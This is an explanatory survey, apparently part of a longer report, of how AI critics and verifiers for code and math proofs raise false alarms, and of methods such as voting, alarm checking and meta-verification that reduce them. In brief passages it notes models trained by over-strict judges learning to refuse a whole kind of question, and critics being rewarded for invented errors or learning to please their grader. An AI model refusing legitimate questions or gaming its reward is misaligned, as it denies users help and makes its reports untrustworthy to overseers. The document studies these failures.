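Contractors agreed more easily on which critique was better when they knew where the bug was. They agreed less about whether a critique had invented a problem than about whether it had caught the bug, so the ratings were a less reliable measure of false alarms than of detection. Most of the training code contained a bug, so CriticGPT probably got little practice at approving correct code.

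After training, the researchers used a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control how many problems a critique alleged. The program makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and samples four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, and repeats this until it has generated 28 critiques over four rounds. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

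reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, but with a modifier of 0.3, the long one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. A higher modifier therefore produces more comprehensive critiques, but also more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Because the search forces a first comment, it seems unable to return a critique with no objections, even when the code is correct.

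One printed critique contains both kinds of comment. The task was to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir", and the program checked whether a file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly objected that a similarly named folder would pass the check. It also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

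The researchers then had contractors compare critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs:

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person working alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person working alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These preferences don't measure false alarms. McAleese and colleagues chart the rates of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks without giving exact figures, but the order is clear. People working alone had the lowest rate, followed by teams of a person and CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, and no setting of the search matched the teams' combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy. The people in the teams often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so removing false alarms was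 probably much of their contribution.

People don't catch every false alarm, though. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that the contractors sometimes mislabeled answers after reading about a hallucinated problem. In another experiment, an early critic didn't significantly help people decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of which weren't code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it alleged a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other 76 percent of alarms were false or concerned something less serious. A second contractor working without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers. Reading about four alarms to find one bad answer could be worthwhile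 for someone cleaning up training data, but a programmer trying to finish a task might soon stop reading.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favors precision

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, and chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, so it protects nobody however many bugs it can find. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

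P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Setting this to zero gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a comment is worthwhile:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that catching a bug saves 200 dollars, checking a comment takes 20 dollars' worth of time, and a false alarm does another 30 dollars' worth of damage through distraction and lost trust. The reviewer should then report a suspected bug if the bug is at least 22 percent likely to be real. If catching a typo saves only 10 dollars, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the reviewer should stay silent even when certain. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good.

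Developers can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed bugs with instructions, which range from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible. In tests, the first kind gave higher precision and the second found more of the real bugs. On GitHub, Codex reports only issues in its two most serious classes, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team that wants to hear about typos can tell it to treat them as P1. Filtering by severity removes nitpicks but is less effective against hallucinated errors, because a critic can invent serious bugs as well as trivial ones.

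More specific instructions can give the reviewer information it lacks. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes rules that a team writes for its own code, such as not renaming a message that another program relies on. With these rules, the reviewer made 98 percent of the required comments, compared with 58.3 percent in the baseline. The tests also included safe changes that should draw no comment, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them. Srikanth warns that broad rules easily create noise and recommends trying each rule on one change that breaks it, one that looks similar but is safe, and one that is unrelated.

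In practice, authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that Codex wrote by itself, and 46 percent of those comments led to a further change. These figures suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure alarm precision. An author may ignore a correct comment or follow a false one, and people who react to comments may not be typical. The figures also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

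Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for critics that supply training rewards, and consider over-sensitivity acceptable there. The experiments with random false alarms support this, since those false alarms mostly slowed training. Over-sensitivity is riskier when the false alarms follow a pattern. Models trained with Yue and Vance's judges, for example, learned to refuse a whole kind of question.

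### Voting over several runs

A developer can also run a critic several times and decide how many alarms it takes to reject a solution. Pessimistic verification rejects a solution after a single alarm. Majority voting rejects it if more than half of the runs raise an alarm. Other thresholds are possible, such as two alarms out of five runs.

The effect depends on whether the critic makes the same mistakes in each run. The table shows the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate, after five runs of a critic whose single-run rates are 10 percent and 60 percent. In the "partly repeated" column, the critic always rejects 5 percent of correct solutions and never catches 20 percent of flawed ones, and its other verdicts vary independently from run to run.

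| Rule | Independent runs | Partly repeated mistakes | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on any alarm | 41% / 99% | 28% / 80% | 10% / 60% |
| Reject on two or more | 8% / 91% | 7% / 79% | 10% / 60% |
| Reject on three or more (majority) | 1% / 68% | 5% / 72% | 10% / 60% |

With independent runs, requiring two alarms improves both rates over a single run, because the extra runs average out random mistakes. With identical runs, the developer pays five times as much for the same verdict. When some mistakes repeat across runs, no threshold can remove the false alarms on the 5 percent of correct solutions that the critic always rejects. The programs in *VerifierBench* that rejected every case of their task are an extreme example, because running them again would produce the same verdicts.

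Running a critic repeatedly can even make the accepted solutions worse. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes programs that accept a solution only if every run of the critic accepts it. The flawed solutions that pass several runs tend to be the ones the critic consistently fails to catch, while each extra run may reject a correct solution.

For instance, suppose that half of all solutions are correct and that the critic accepts each of these 80 percent of the time, independently in each run. It always accepts the same tenth of the flawed solutions and accepts each of the others 30 percent of the time, also independently. If only solutions accepted in every run are kept, 68 percent of them are correct after one run. This rises to 80 percent after three runs, then falls to 76 percent after five and 52 percent after ten. Han shows that another run helps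 only if the critic is still more likely to accept the remaining correct solutions than the remaining flawed ones. Checks that use a different model or source of evidence are therefore more useful than further runs of the same critic.

### Rejecting a proof on any alarm

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the strictest rule on competition proofs. Rejecting a proof if any run of the critic raised an alarm improved the critic's performance steadily as the number of runs grew, while majority voting barely changed it.

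This makes sense if many flawed proofs contain an error that the critic detects only occasionally. If it detects an error in 30 percent of independent runs, a majority of five runs will detect it only 16 percent of the time, but at least one run will detect it 83 percent of the time.

Their best method also varies how much of the proof the critic checks at once. The critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof as context, and stops at the first level where it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's detection rate on 1,000 proofs rose from about 66 to 82 percent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 8.3 to 15.0 percent. If each of seven checks had an independent 8.3 percent chance of a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would have been about 45 percent.

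The critic's instructions may have helped limit the increase, since they tell it to accept a proof whose only problems are minor and easy to fix. Mahdavi and colleagues saw a much larger increase when every step had to pass, though they used a different model and prompt.

Huang and colleagues also read some of the alarms on proofs labeled correct and sorted them by what the critic had found:

| Critic | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
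|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If these judgments are right, the benchmark overstates the false-alarm rates of the three stronger critics, while nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's alarms really were false. The samples are small, and the people who judged the objections also developed the method, so an independent review would be more convincing. But the difference suggests that rejecting reasoning whenever the critic raises an alarm is much riskier with a weak critic.

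Pessimistic verification also costs more to run. With GPT-5-mini, checking a proof once cost 0.6 cents, the progressive method cost 1.4 cents, and checking the whole proof 12 times cost 7.1 cents. The harmonic means of the two accuracies were 78, 85 and 87 respectively, so the progressive method achieved most of the improvement of 12 full checks at a fifth of the price.

### Accepting a proof with eight votes out of twelve

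Naik and colleagues chose a less extreme threshold when they replaced their first, overly strict set of prompts. The new method calls the critic 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts. The program accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it, so five objections are enough to reject it.

With this method, gpt-oss-120B missed 14 percent of errors on 1,000 competition proofs. Its false-alarm rate was also 14 percent, compared with up to 37.3 percent for single prompts from the first set. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the voting rule, because the new prompts were also more lenient. One of them includes instructions to look for "real flaws, not nitpicks" and to accept small gaps that are easy to fill.

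Naik and colleagues also ran their best single prompt 12 times. Even with the threshold that worked best in hindsight, this was less accurate than using different prompts, and the verdict changed more often when they repeated the test. They attribute this to correlated votes. If a prompt accepts a given proof about two thirds of the time, around eight of 12 runs will accept it, and a single changed vote can reverse the verdict. Combining all the instructions in one prompt didn't help much either, so the benefit seems to come from separate checks that look for different things.

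### Unanimous and majority acceptance

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compares voting rules for three inexpensive open models. Each model graded 1,000 competition proofs with access to a reference solution, and a proof counted as correct if human graders gave it at least 6 points out of 7. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the critic accepts, so the false-alarm rate is one minus recall. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

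| Critic or rule | Accepted proofs that are correct | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 4.7% | 72% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 11.1% | 82% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 18.8% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority must accept | 74.4% | 8.8% | 84% | 95% |
| All three must accept | 85.5% | 22.3% | 93% | 89% |

Accepting a proof only when every critic accepted it gave the highest precision. Under this rule, 85.5% of accepted proofs were correct, so it might suit a developer who publishes whatever the critics accept. Majority voting had the highest recall of the voting rules, accepting 91.2% of the correct proofs, although Gemma alone accepted even more. A larger share of the proofs it rejected were actually flawed than under the unanimous rule, so it would waste less of an editor's time if the editor reads every rejection.

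The choice can be made by comparing the harm from missed errors with the harm from false alarms. Switching from majority voting to unanimity prevented 62 missed errors and added 46 false alarms, so it was worthwhile if a missed error was more than about three quarters as harmful as a false alarm. This threshold depends on the share of proofs that are flawed, which was two thirds here. If only a tenth were flawed, at the same rates, a missed error would have to be about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the switch.

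Unanimity tied with the other voting rules in how often it agreed with the human graders on 600 proofs set aside for a final test. Grayzel had expected it to agree most often. The trade-off between precision and recall appeared again on those proofs and on a second benchmark. But unanimity's false-alarm rate on the second benchmark was 41.5 percent, almost twice as high as on the first. The best of the three models on one benchmark was the worst on the other. A developer can't assume that a threshold chosen on one set of proofs will give the same error rates on another.

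### What a threshold cannot do

For a given set of critic outputs, changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed errors, or the reverse. This may reduce the total harm from these mistakes, but it doesn't make the critic better at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. In the experiments, voting did better than single runs when the extra runs or models added information, and the threshold then determined how that information was used.

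Telling the Codex reviewer to report only certain and critical bugs reduced false alarms but also led it to miss more bugs. By contrast, letting GPT-5 read the whole code repository and run the code reduced false alarms and helped it catch more critical bugs, because it could look up what it would otherwise have had to guess.

To choose a threshold, a developer can run the critic on labeled solutions from the solver it will check, calculate the average loss at each setting, and choose the setting with the lowest. If even that loss is too high, the developer needs a better critic or a way to check individual alarms before acting on them.

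## Checking each alleged error, at run time and in training

Deciding whether one objection holds is usually easier than searching a whole solution for errors. A second pass that checks each of the critic's objections can therefore discard many invented or trivial errors before anyone acts on them. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline includes an optional step of this kind, but they never tested it separately.

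*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* offers some evidence that judging an alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. It reports tests of gpt-oss-120b on 94 solutions to research-level problems and on individual errors alleged in such solutions. For a random pair of one flawed and one valid solution, the model's votes ranked the flawed one as worse about 68 percent of the time. For a random pair of one substantial error and one invented or minor one, they ranked the substantial error as worse about 90 percent of the time. The second figure is less certain because another language model, not a human expert, decided which errors were substantial.

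### How OSVerify works

The method in that paper, OSVerify, separates searching from checking:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable boundary, then splits each half again, unless a part is too short to divide. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping parts.
2. For each part, the model lists possible errors. It quotes the passage, explains what is wrong and describes how the error affects the result. It always sees the full problem and solution, so that it doesn't object to a step because the justification is in another part.
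3. The same model then checks each alleged error separately, 16 times, and labels it not real, minor or substantial.
4. An error's score is the share of checks that label it substantial, and the solution's score is the highest score of any of its errors. The program rejects the solution if this reaches a chosen threshold.

In the theatre problem, Critic A's claim that 18 × 24 is 422 and Critic B's misquotation of step 2 should both get the label "not real". Critic C's complaint about the digit-sum rule should get "minor", because the proof of the rule is missing but the solution doesn't need it.

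The first-stage prompt instructs the model to lean towards reporting a gap if the argument depends on it, since a later check will follow. The second-stage prompt instead instructs it to treat wrongly rejecting a solution as worse than missing an error. The checker must restate the exact claim in dispute, check that any counterexample the objection relies on satisfies every assumption of that claim, and distinguish a missing explanation from a false conclusion. These instructions target misreadings that a critic can easily make when looking for faults.

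One confirmed error is enough to reject a solution, so a wide search for errors is safe only if the checker rarely confirms a false one.

### Detecting errors under a cap on false alarms

OSVerify's goal is to detect as many flawed solutions as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen cap. This suits research problems, where valid solutions are rare and a wrongly rejected one may be a lost discovery. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For each valid solution that survives, an expert has to read an average of

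1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p(1 − f))

solutions. If 5 percent of solutions are valid and the critic wrongly rejects 5 percent of those, the expert reads about 13 solutions at a detection rate of 38.4 percent, 7 at 70.4 percent and 3 at 89.6 percent.

The table shows the detection rates of three methods on Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions to Putnam competition problems. It also shows results on Hard2Verify and on FirstProof-Eval, the set of research-level solutions. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, with 16 votes on each solution or alleged error.

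| Benchmark | Cap on false alarms | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With a cap of 0 percent, the untrained version of OSVerify failed completely on Putnam100 because it could meet the cap only by accepting every solution. At least one valid solution must have contained an alleged error that the checker called substantial in all 16 votes, so any threshold that rejected other solutions would have rejected that one too.

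Training removed this obstacle. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the checker for correctly deciding whether an alleged error was substantial. Every error alleged in a valid solution counted as not substantial. In a flawed solution, an alleged error counted as substantial only if a model with access to a reference answer confirmed it in at least three of five attempts. Without this check, the detection rate on Putnam100 at the 5 percent cap was 84.8 percent instead of 89.6, probably because some invented errors in flawed solutions then counted as substantial.

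The Putnam100 results, however, may overstate how well the method works. All the valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote the flawed ones. A checker could learn to recognize the style of official solutions, and 774 of the 903 "not substantial" training examples came from Putnam problems. Training helped much less on FirstProof-Eval and slightly lowered detection on Hard2Verify. The Hard2Verify comparison is more convincing evidence for the untrained method, because models wrote both its valid and its flawed solutions.

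The caps are also less precise than they look. A 5 percent cap allows two rejected solutions out of 50 on Putnam100 and only one on each of the other benchmarks. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions they reported results on, which a developer can't do with new solutions.

To imitate real use, the researchers chose new thresholds for the untrained version with 100 other valid Putnam solutions. For 90 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, no more than one of the 100 may be rejected. With its threshold set this way, OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and 45 of the 58 flawed ones. Whole-solution voting rejected no solutions, valid or flawed. A developer can use the same procedure with about 100 solutions known to be correct, as long as they resemble the solutions the critic will judge.

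### Alarms that turned out to be correct

While preparing their tests, the OSVerify researchers re-examined all 200 solutions in Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 labeled error-free contained a false step or a serious omission. A human expert confirmed the changes. One of these solutions concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every internal cut runs all the way across. For example, if the top half of a square is a single rectangle and the bottom half consists of two squares, the cut between those squares stops halfway up.

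These corrections affect the false-alarm rates that Pandit and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 42 solutions. If those 6 included all five mislabeled solutions, it raised one false alarm on the other 37, a rate of 3 percent. If they included none, the rate was 16 percent.

The researchers also used stronger models to run OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived after corrections. This is evidence that the method finds real errors in research, but the paper doesn't report how many allegations the experts dismissed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

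### The cost of checking

On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, including the models' reasoning. Checking the alleged errors took about half of these tokens, and splitting the solution and proposing errors took the rest. Each solution had only 3.4 alleged errors on average, but the program checked each one 16 times.

Even when each method was given about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution, with false alarms capped at 5 percent, voting detected 41 percent of flawed solutions, OSVerify 86 percent, and the version with a trained checker 95 percent. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve voting at all. But a developer who can tolerate more false alarms needs fewer checks. At a cap of 10 percent, the results usually leveled off after relatively few votes, while more votes helped under stricter caps.

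### Rewarding a critic for its reasons

A developer can also check alleged errors while training a critic, so that the critic learns not to invent them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic that reviews a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They first trained it with a reward based on how close its score s′ was to an expert's score s:

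R = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. If a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false, a critic that gives it 0 for a hallucinated error in the second step still gets the full reward. Training can therefore reinforce hallucinated errors even though it rewards only correct scores.

Their remedy is meta-verification, in which another model checks whether the errors the critic alleges exist and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the critic's reviews, and Shao and colleagues used those ratings to train the meta-verifier. It gives a review 0 if all the alleged errors are unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and normally 1 if all are real or the review alleges none. Multiplying the score reward by this rating closes the loophole, as the following cases show. (A further factor, which only checks the format of the review, is 1 in all of them.)

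| Score the proof deserves | Critic's score | Alleged errors | Score-only reward | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | real | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | invented | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | invented | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | invented | 0 | 0 |

Meta-verification changes the reward most for flawed proofs. On a correct proof, the score-only reward already penalizes a false alarm, because a critic that gives a low score loses half or all of its reward. So meta-verification should mainly improve the reasons a critic gives when it is right to reject a proof.

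The published results fit this. The average quality of the critic's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This is evidence that the critic gave better reasons, but it doesn't by itself show that the critic rejected fewer correct proofs. Overall accuracy could stay the same if false alarms fell and missed errors rose, or the reverse, and Shao and colleagues don't report the two separately. The quality ratings also came from the meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write reviews that model scores highly. Expert ratings would be a stronger test.

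A meta-verifier also can't correct a standard that is too strict. The scoring rules in *DeepSeekMath-V2* require a solution to prove any result it cites from a paper, and the meta-verifier judges reviews by the same rules. It should therefore approve an objection that the solution doesn't prove a cited result, even if most mathematicians would accept the citation.

### Using the checks to label new proofs

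Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new training proofs. The critic reviewed each proof several times, and several meta-verification runs voted on each review that alleged a problem. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score passed the vote, the program gave the proof that score. If no review had a confirmed problem, it labeled the proof correct. Otherwise, it discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

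A single invented error therefore can't cause a correct proof to be labeled as flawed in the training data. Without this protection, the critic would learn from its own false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure completely replaced human labeling. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't report how often the two disagreed.

The finished model, which both writes and reviews proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition after many rounds of revision. Its proofs of the fully solved problems each passed all 64 reviews. If each review had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 53 percent of the time. The reviewer must therefore have rarely objected to these proofs, but this doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate in general, because the system had already rewritten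 the proofs in response to earlier reviews.

Having a model criticize its own review of a solution doesn't always produce better training labels. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to label solutions for training critics. In one method, a model reviewed a solution 16 times and the program picked a review that agreed with the majority verdict. In another, the model then criticized and revised that review. Among critics trained on these labels, the extra step raised the harmonic mean on ProcessBench from 66.6 to 66.9 for those that gave only verdicts, but lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for those that also gave reasons.

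Majority voting on each step worked better than either method, with harmonic means of 67.5 and 65.7. This may be because Rahman and colleagues had the model criticize a whole review at once and point out any mistakes the review had missed, so the model again had the hard task of searching for errors. OSVerify instead asks about one alleged error at a time and repeats the question.

### The balance of correct and flawed proofs in training

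A critic's false-alarm rate also depends on the share of its training proofs that are correct. Suppose a routine omission is equally common in valid and flawed proofs. If 80 percent of the training proofs are flawed, a critic that rejects every proof with this omission will be right in 80 percent of those cases, and training may reward this over-strict habit. If half are flawed, the critic will be right in only half of those cases, and the habit brings no advantage.

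Kong and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a critic to grade the proofs in their benchmark. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
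| With extra expert-labeled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired correct proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight runs, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts raised the false-alarm rate from 23.9 to 34.5 percent. The reward for reasons is also a form of meta-verification, but here the checking model compares the critic's review with an expert's notes, which is a much easier task. Compared with the verdict-only reward, the reward for reasons raised detection by almost 5 points and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged. The analysis of the reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* would predict this, since the loophole mostly concerns flawed proofs.

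The researchers then added proofs that were hard to judge, most of which contained errors. The critic found more errors but rejected 43 percent of valid proofs. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggested corrections, and kept the repaired versions that GPT-5.5 and another strong model accepted. Adding about 1,200 of these repaired proofs cut the false-alarm rate to 18.6 percent and lowered detection by less than 3 points.

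This was by far the largest reduction in false alarms in the experiment, and probably not due to chance, even with so few test proofs. It suggests that a developer whose trained critic is too strict should look at the mix of training examples before designing a more elaborate reward. Repaired proofs may be especially useful because they resemble flawed ones in subject and style, so the critic can't use those features to tell them apart. But since GPT-5.5 is over-strict, the proofs it approved may be unusually explicit, and a critic trained on them could still object to correct proofs that are less explicit.

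Requiring the critic to accept a proof in all eight runs lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. If the runs had been independent, only about 19 percent of valid proofs would have passed all eight. The critic must therefore have raised false alarms mostly on the same proofs each time, so a more lenient rule would have accepted few of those proofs.

On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2 percent of the valid ones and detected 80.0 percent of the flawed ones. The final system did better on both measures, but it had learned from labels by the same team of experts and may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, while GPT-5.5 had only the instructions. If a tenth of the proofs were flawed, only about 31 percent of even the final system's alarms would be correct.

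The trained OSVerify checker had a more balanced training set from the start, with 903 alleged errors that didn't justify rejection and 784 that did. The program also sampled them to give valid and flawed solutions similar weight. The opposite imbalance can make a critic too lenient, and Agrawal and colleagues suspected this of step-scoring models.

### Recalculating in code

A program can settle some objections more reliably than a second model. In the theatre problem, a calculation could show that Critic A's alarm is false, and a text search could do the same for Critic B's, but neither could settle Critic C's.

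Many systems use programs to find more errors, not to dismiss false alarms. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) combines a model that scores steps with a program that checks the calculations. Adding the program raised the harmonic mean from 62.1 to 69.8 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, and from 60.2 to 68.5 on the Omni-MATH part. The paper describes the program as a hard filter. If this means it can only add rejections, it can't have removed any false alarms, so the improvement must have come entirely from catching more errors.

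A faulty program can even add false alarms. In *T1* (2025), small language models wrote Python code to check solutions. This made the accepted solutions more likely to be correct, but mistakes in the code sometimes caused the system to reject correct solutions. The model that writes the code can misread the solution just as a critic can, and the program then calculates the wrong thing.

Running a calculation reduces false alarms only if the result can override the critic's judgment. *GenPRM* (2025) comes closer to this, because its critic writes and runs code while judging a step and can take the result into account before giving a verdict. It outperformed earlier step-scoring models on ProcessBench. Yet in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, the seven-billion-parameter version still rejected nearly half of the correct steps, so access to code evidently doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm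 rate. A developer could check each alleged miscalculation with a program and drop the allegation if the solution's result is right.

### Rewriting a proof into separate modules

Few objections to advanced proofs are about arithmetic, so a program can't settle most of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* borrows the structure of computer-checked proofs but keeps the text in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results the module relies on are true. A "calibrator" reviews the reported errors and decides which matter under the chosen standard, so a typo doesn't necessarily lead to rejection.

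One olympiad proof shows how stating the premises can help. An earlier part showed that a certain set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. This result was later used to justify a lemma that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since a set could contain 1 and −2. With the earlier result written out next to the lemma, the checker could detect that the lemma was too strong. For a correct proof, the same layout could prevent a critic from overlooking or misquoting an earlier result.

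On Hard2Verify, the researchers compared this modular method with a direct review by the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. They ran each method eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. Both methods found around 90 percent of the wrong steps, but the modular one flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps per proof. However, its alarms on whole proofs were not consistently more precise than those of the direct review. A critic can flag fewer correct steps without rejecting fewer correct proofs if many of the false alarms it avoids are in proofs it rejects anyway.

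The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs with detailed referee reports. In a single run, the modular method found 66 percent of the errors the referees had identified, compared with 54 percent for the direct review. With each method, about a quarter of the alleged errors were false. Only 3 of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to show how often each method would reject a valid research proof.

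If the model leaves out a premise when rewriting, the checker may correctly object to the rewritten module even though the original proof was sound. The system can compare the new version with the original and repair differences, but it may miss some. An objection should therefore count only if it also applies to the original text.

OSVerify can supply that check. Its researchers used the modular method to find errors in Hard2Verify solutions, then checked each alleged error separately against the whole solution. With no false alarms allowed, this detected 92.6 percent of flawed solutions, compared with 0 percent for voting over repeated runs of the modular method. But the result depends on only 37 valid solutions and on a threshold chosen with the test labels.

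### Will the second model repeat the mistake?

With all of these methods, the second model may misread the solution in the same way as the first. A confirmed alarm would then look more trustworthy without being more likely to be correct.

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much this matters. They used it for false claims that two models both accept, but it applies equally to correct solutions that two critics both reject. If their false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, they both reject a share

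f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

of correct solutions. Suppose that both rates are 20 percent and that the program keeps an alarm only if both critics raise it. With independent mistakes, 4 percent of correct solutions would still be rejected, so the second critic would remove 80 percent of the false alarms. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure would be 9.8 percent, and the second critic would remove only about half.

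At GPT-5.5's rates on Kong and colleagues' benchmark, only 28 percent of its alarms would be correct if a tenth of the proofs were flawed. If a checker reviewed each alarm and dismissed 80 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the correct ones, 63 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. If it dismissed only half of the false alarms and still 10 percent of the correct ones, the figure would be 41 percent.

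Using a model from another family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's judgments from its internal states. The correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly. In the example above, reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower joint false alarms from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Reducing each critic's false-alarm rate from 20 to 15 percent at the original correlation would lower them to 6.8 percent, so choosing a more accurate checker can matter more than choosing an unrelated one.

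Those two aims may conflict, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most accurate models also made the most similar errors. Critics do share false alarms, at least outside mathematics. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), two critics checked claims against medical guidelines, and a later audit found 113 cases in which both had refuted a claim without good reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models made nearly all the same confident mistakes as a different kind of judge, including a tendency to grade more harshly than people.

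Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. The average overlap was 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined mistakes that both made, independent judges that each err 30 percent of the time would overlap by about 18 percent. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, and a judge with different habits could dismiss such objections.

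A second model can also raise new false alarms if it searches for errors again instead of checking the first model's allegations. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from other developers reviewed code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. By a rough keyword count, 9 percent of their alarms that matched no planted error came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A checker with the same gap would confirm such an alarm, but one that could look up the documentation would probably dismiss it.

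OSVerify's results show that a model can usefully check the errors it proposes. In the main experiments, gpt-oss-120b both proposed the errors and checked them, and it did much better than when it voted on whole solutions. Asking a narrower question evidently removes some mistakes, but it didn't remove the unanimous false alarm on Putnam100. To correct that, the untrained model needed either new training or evidence from elsewhere.

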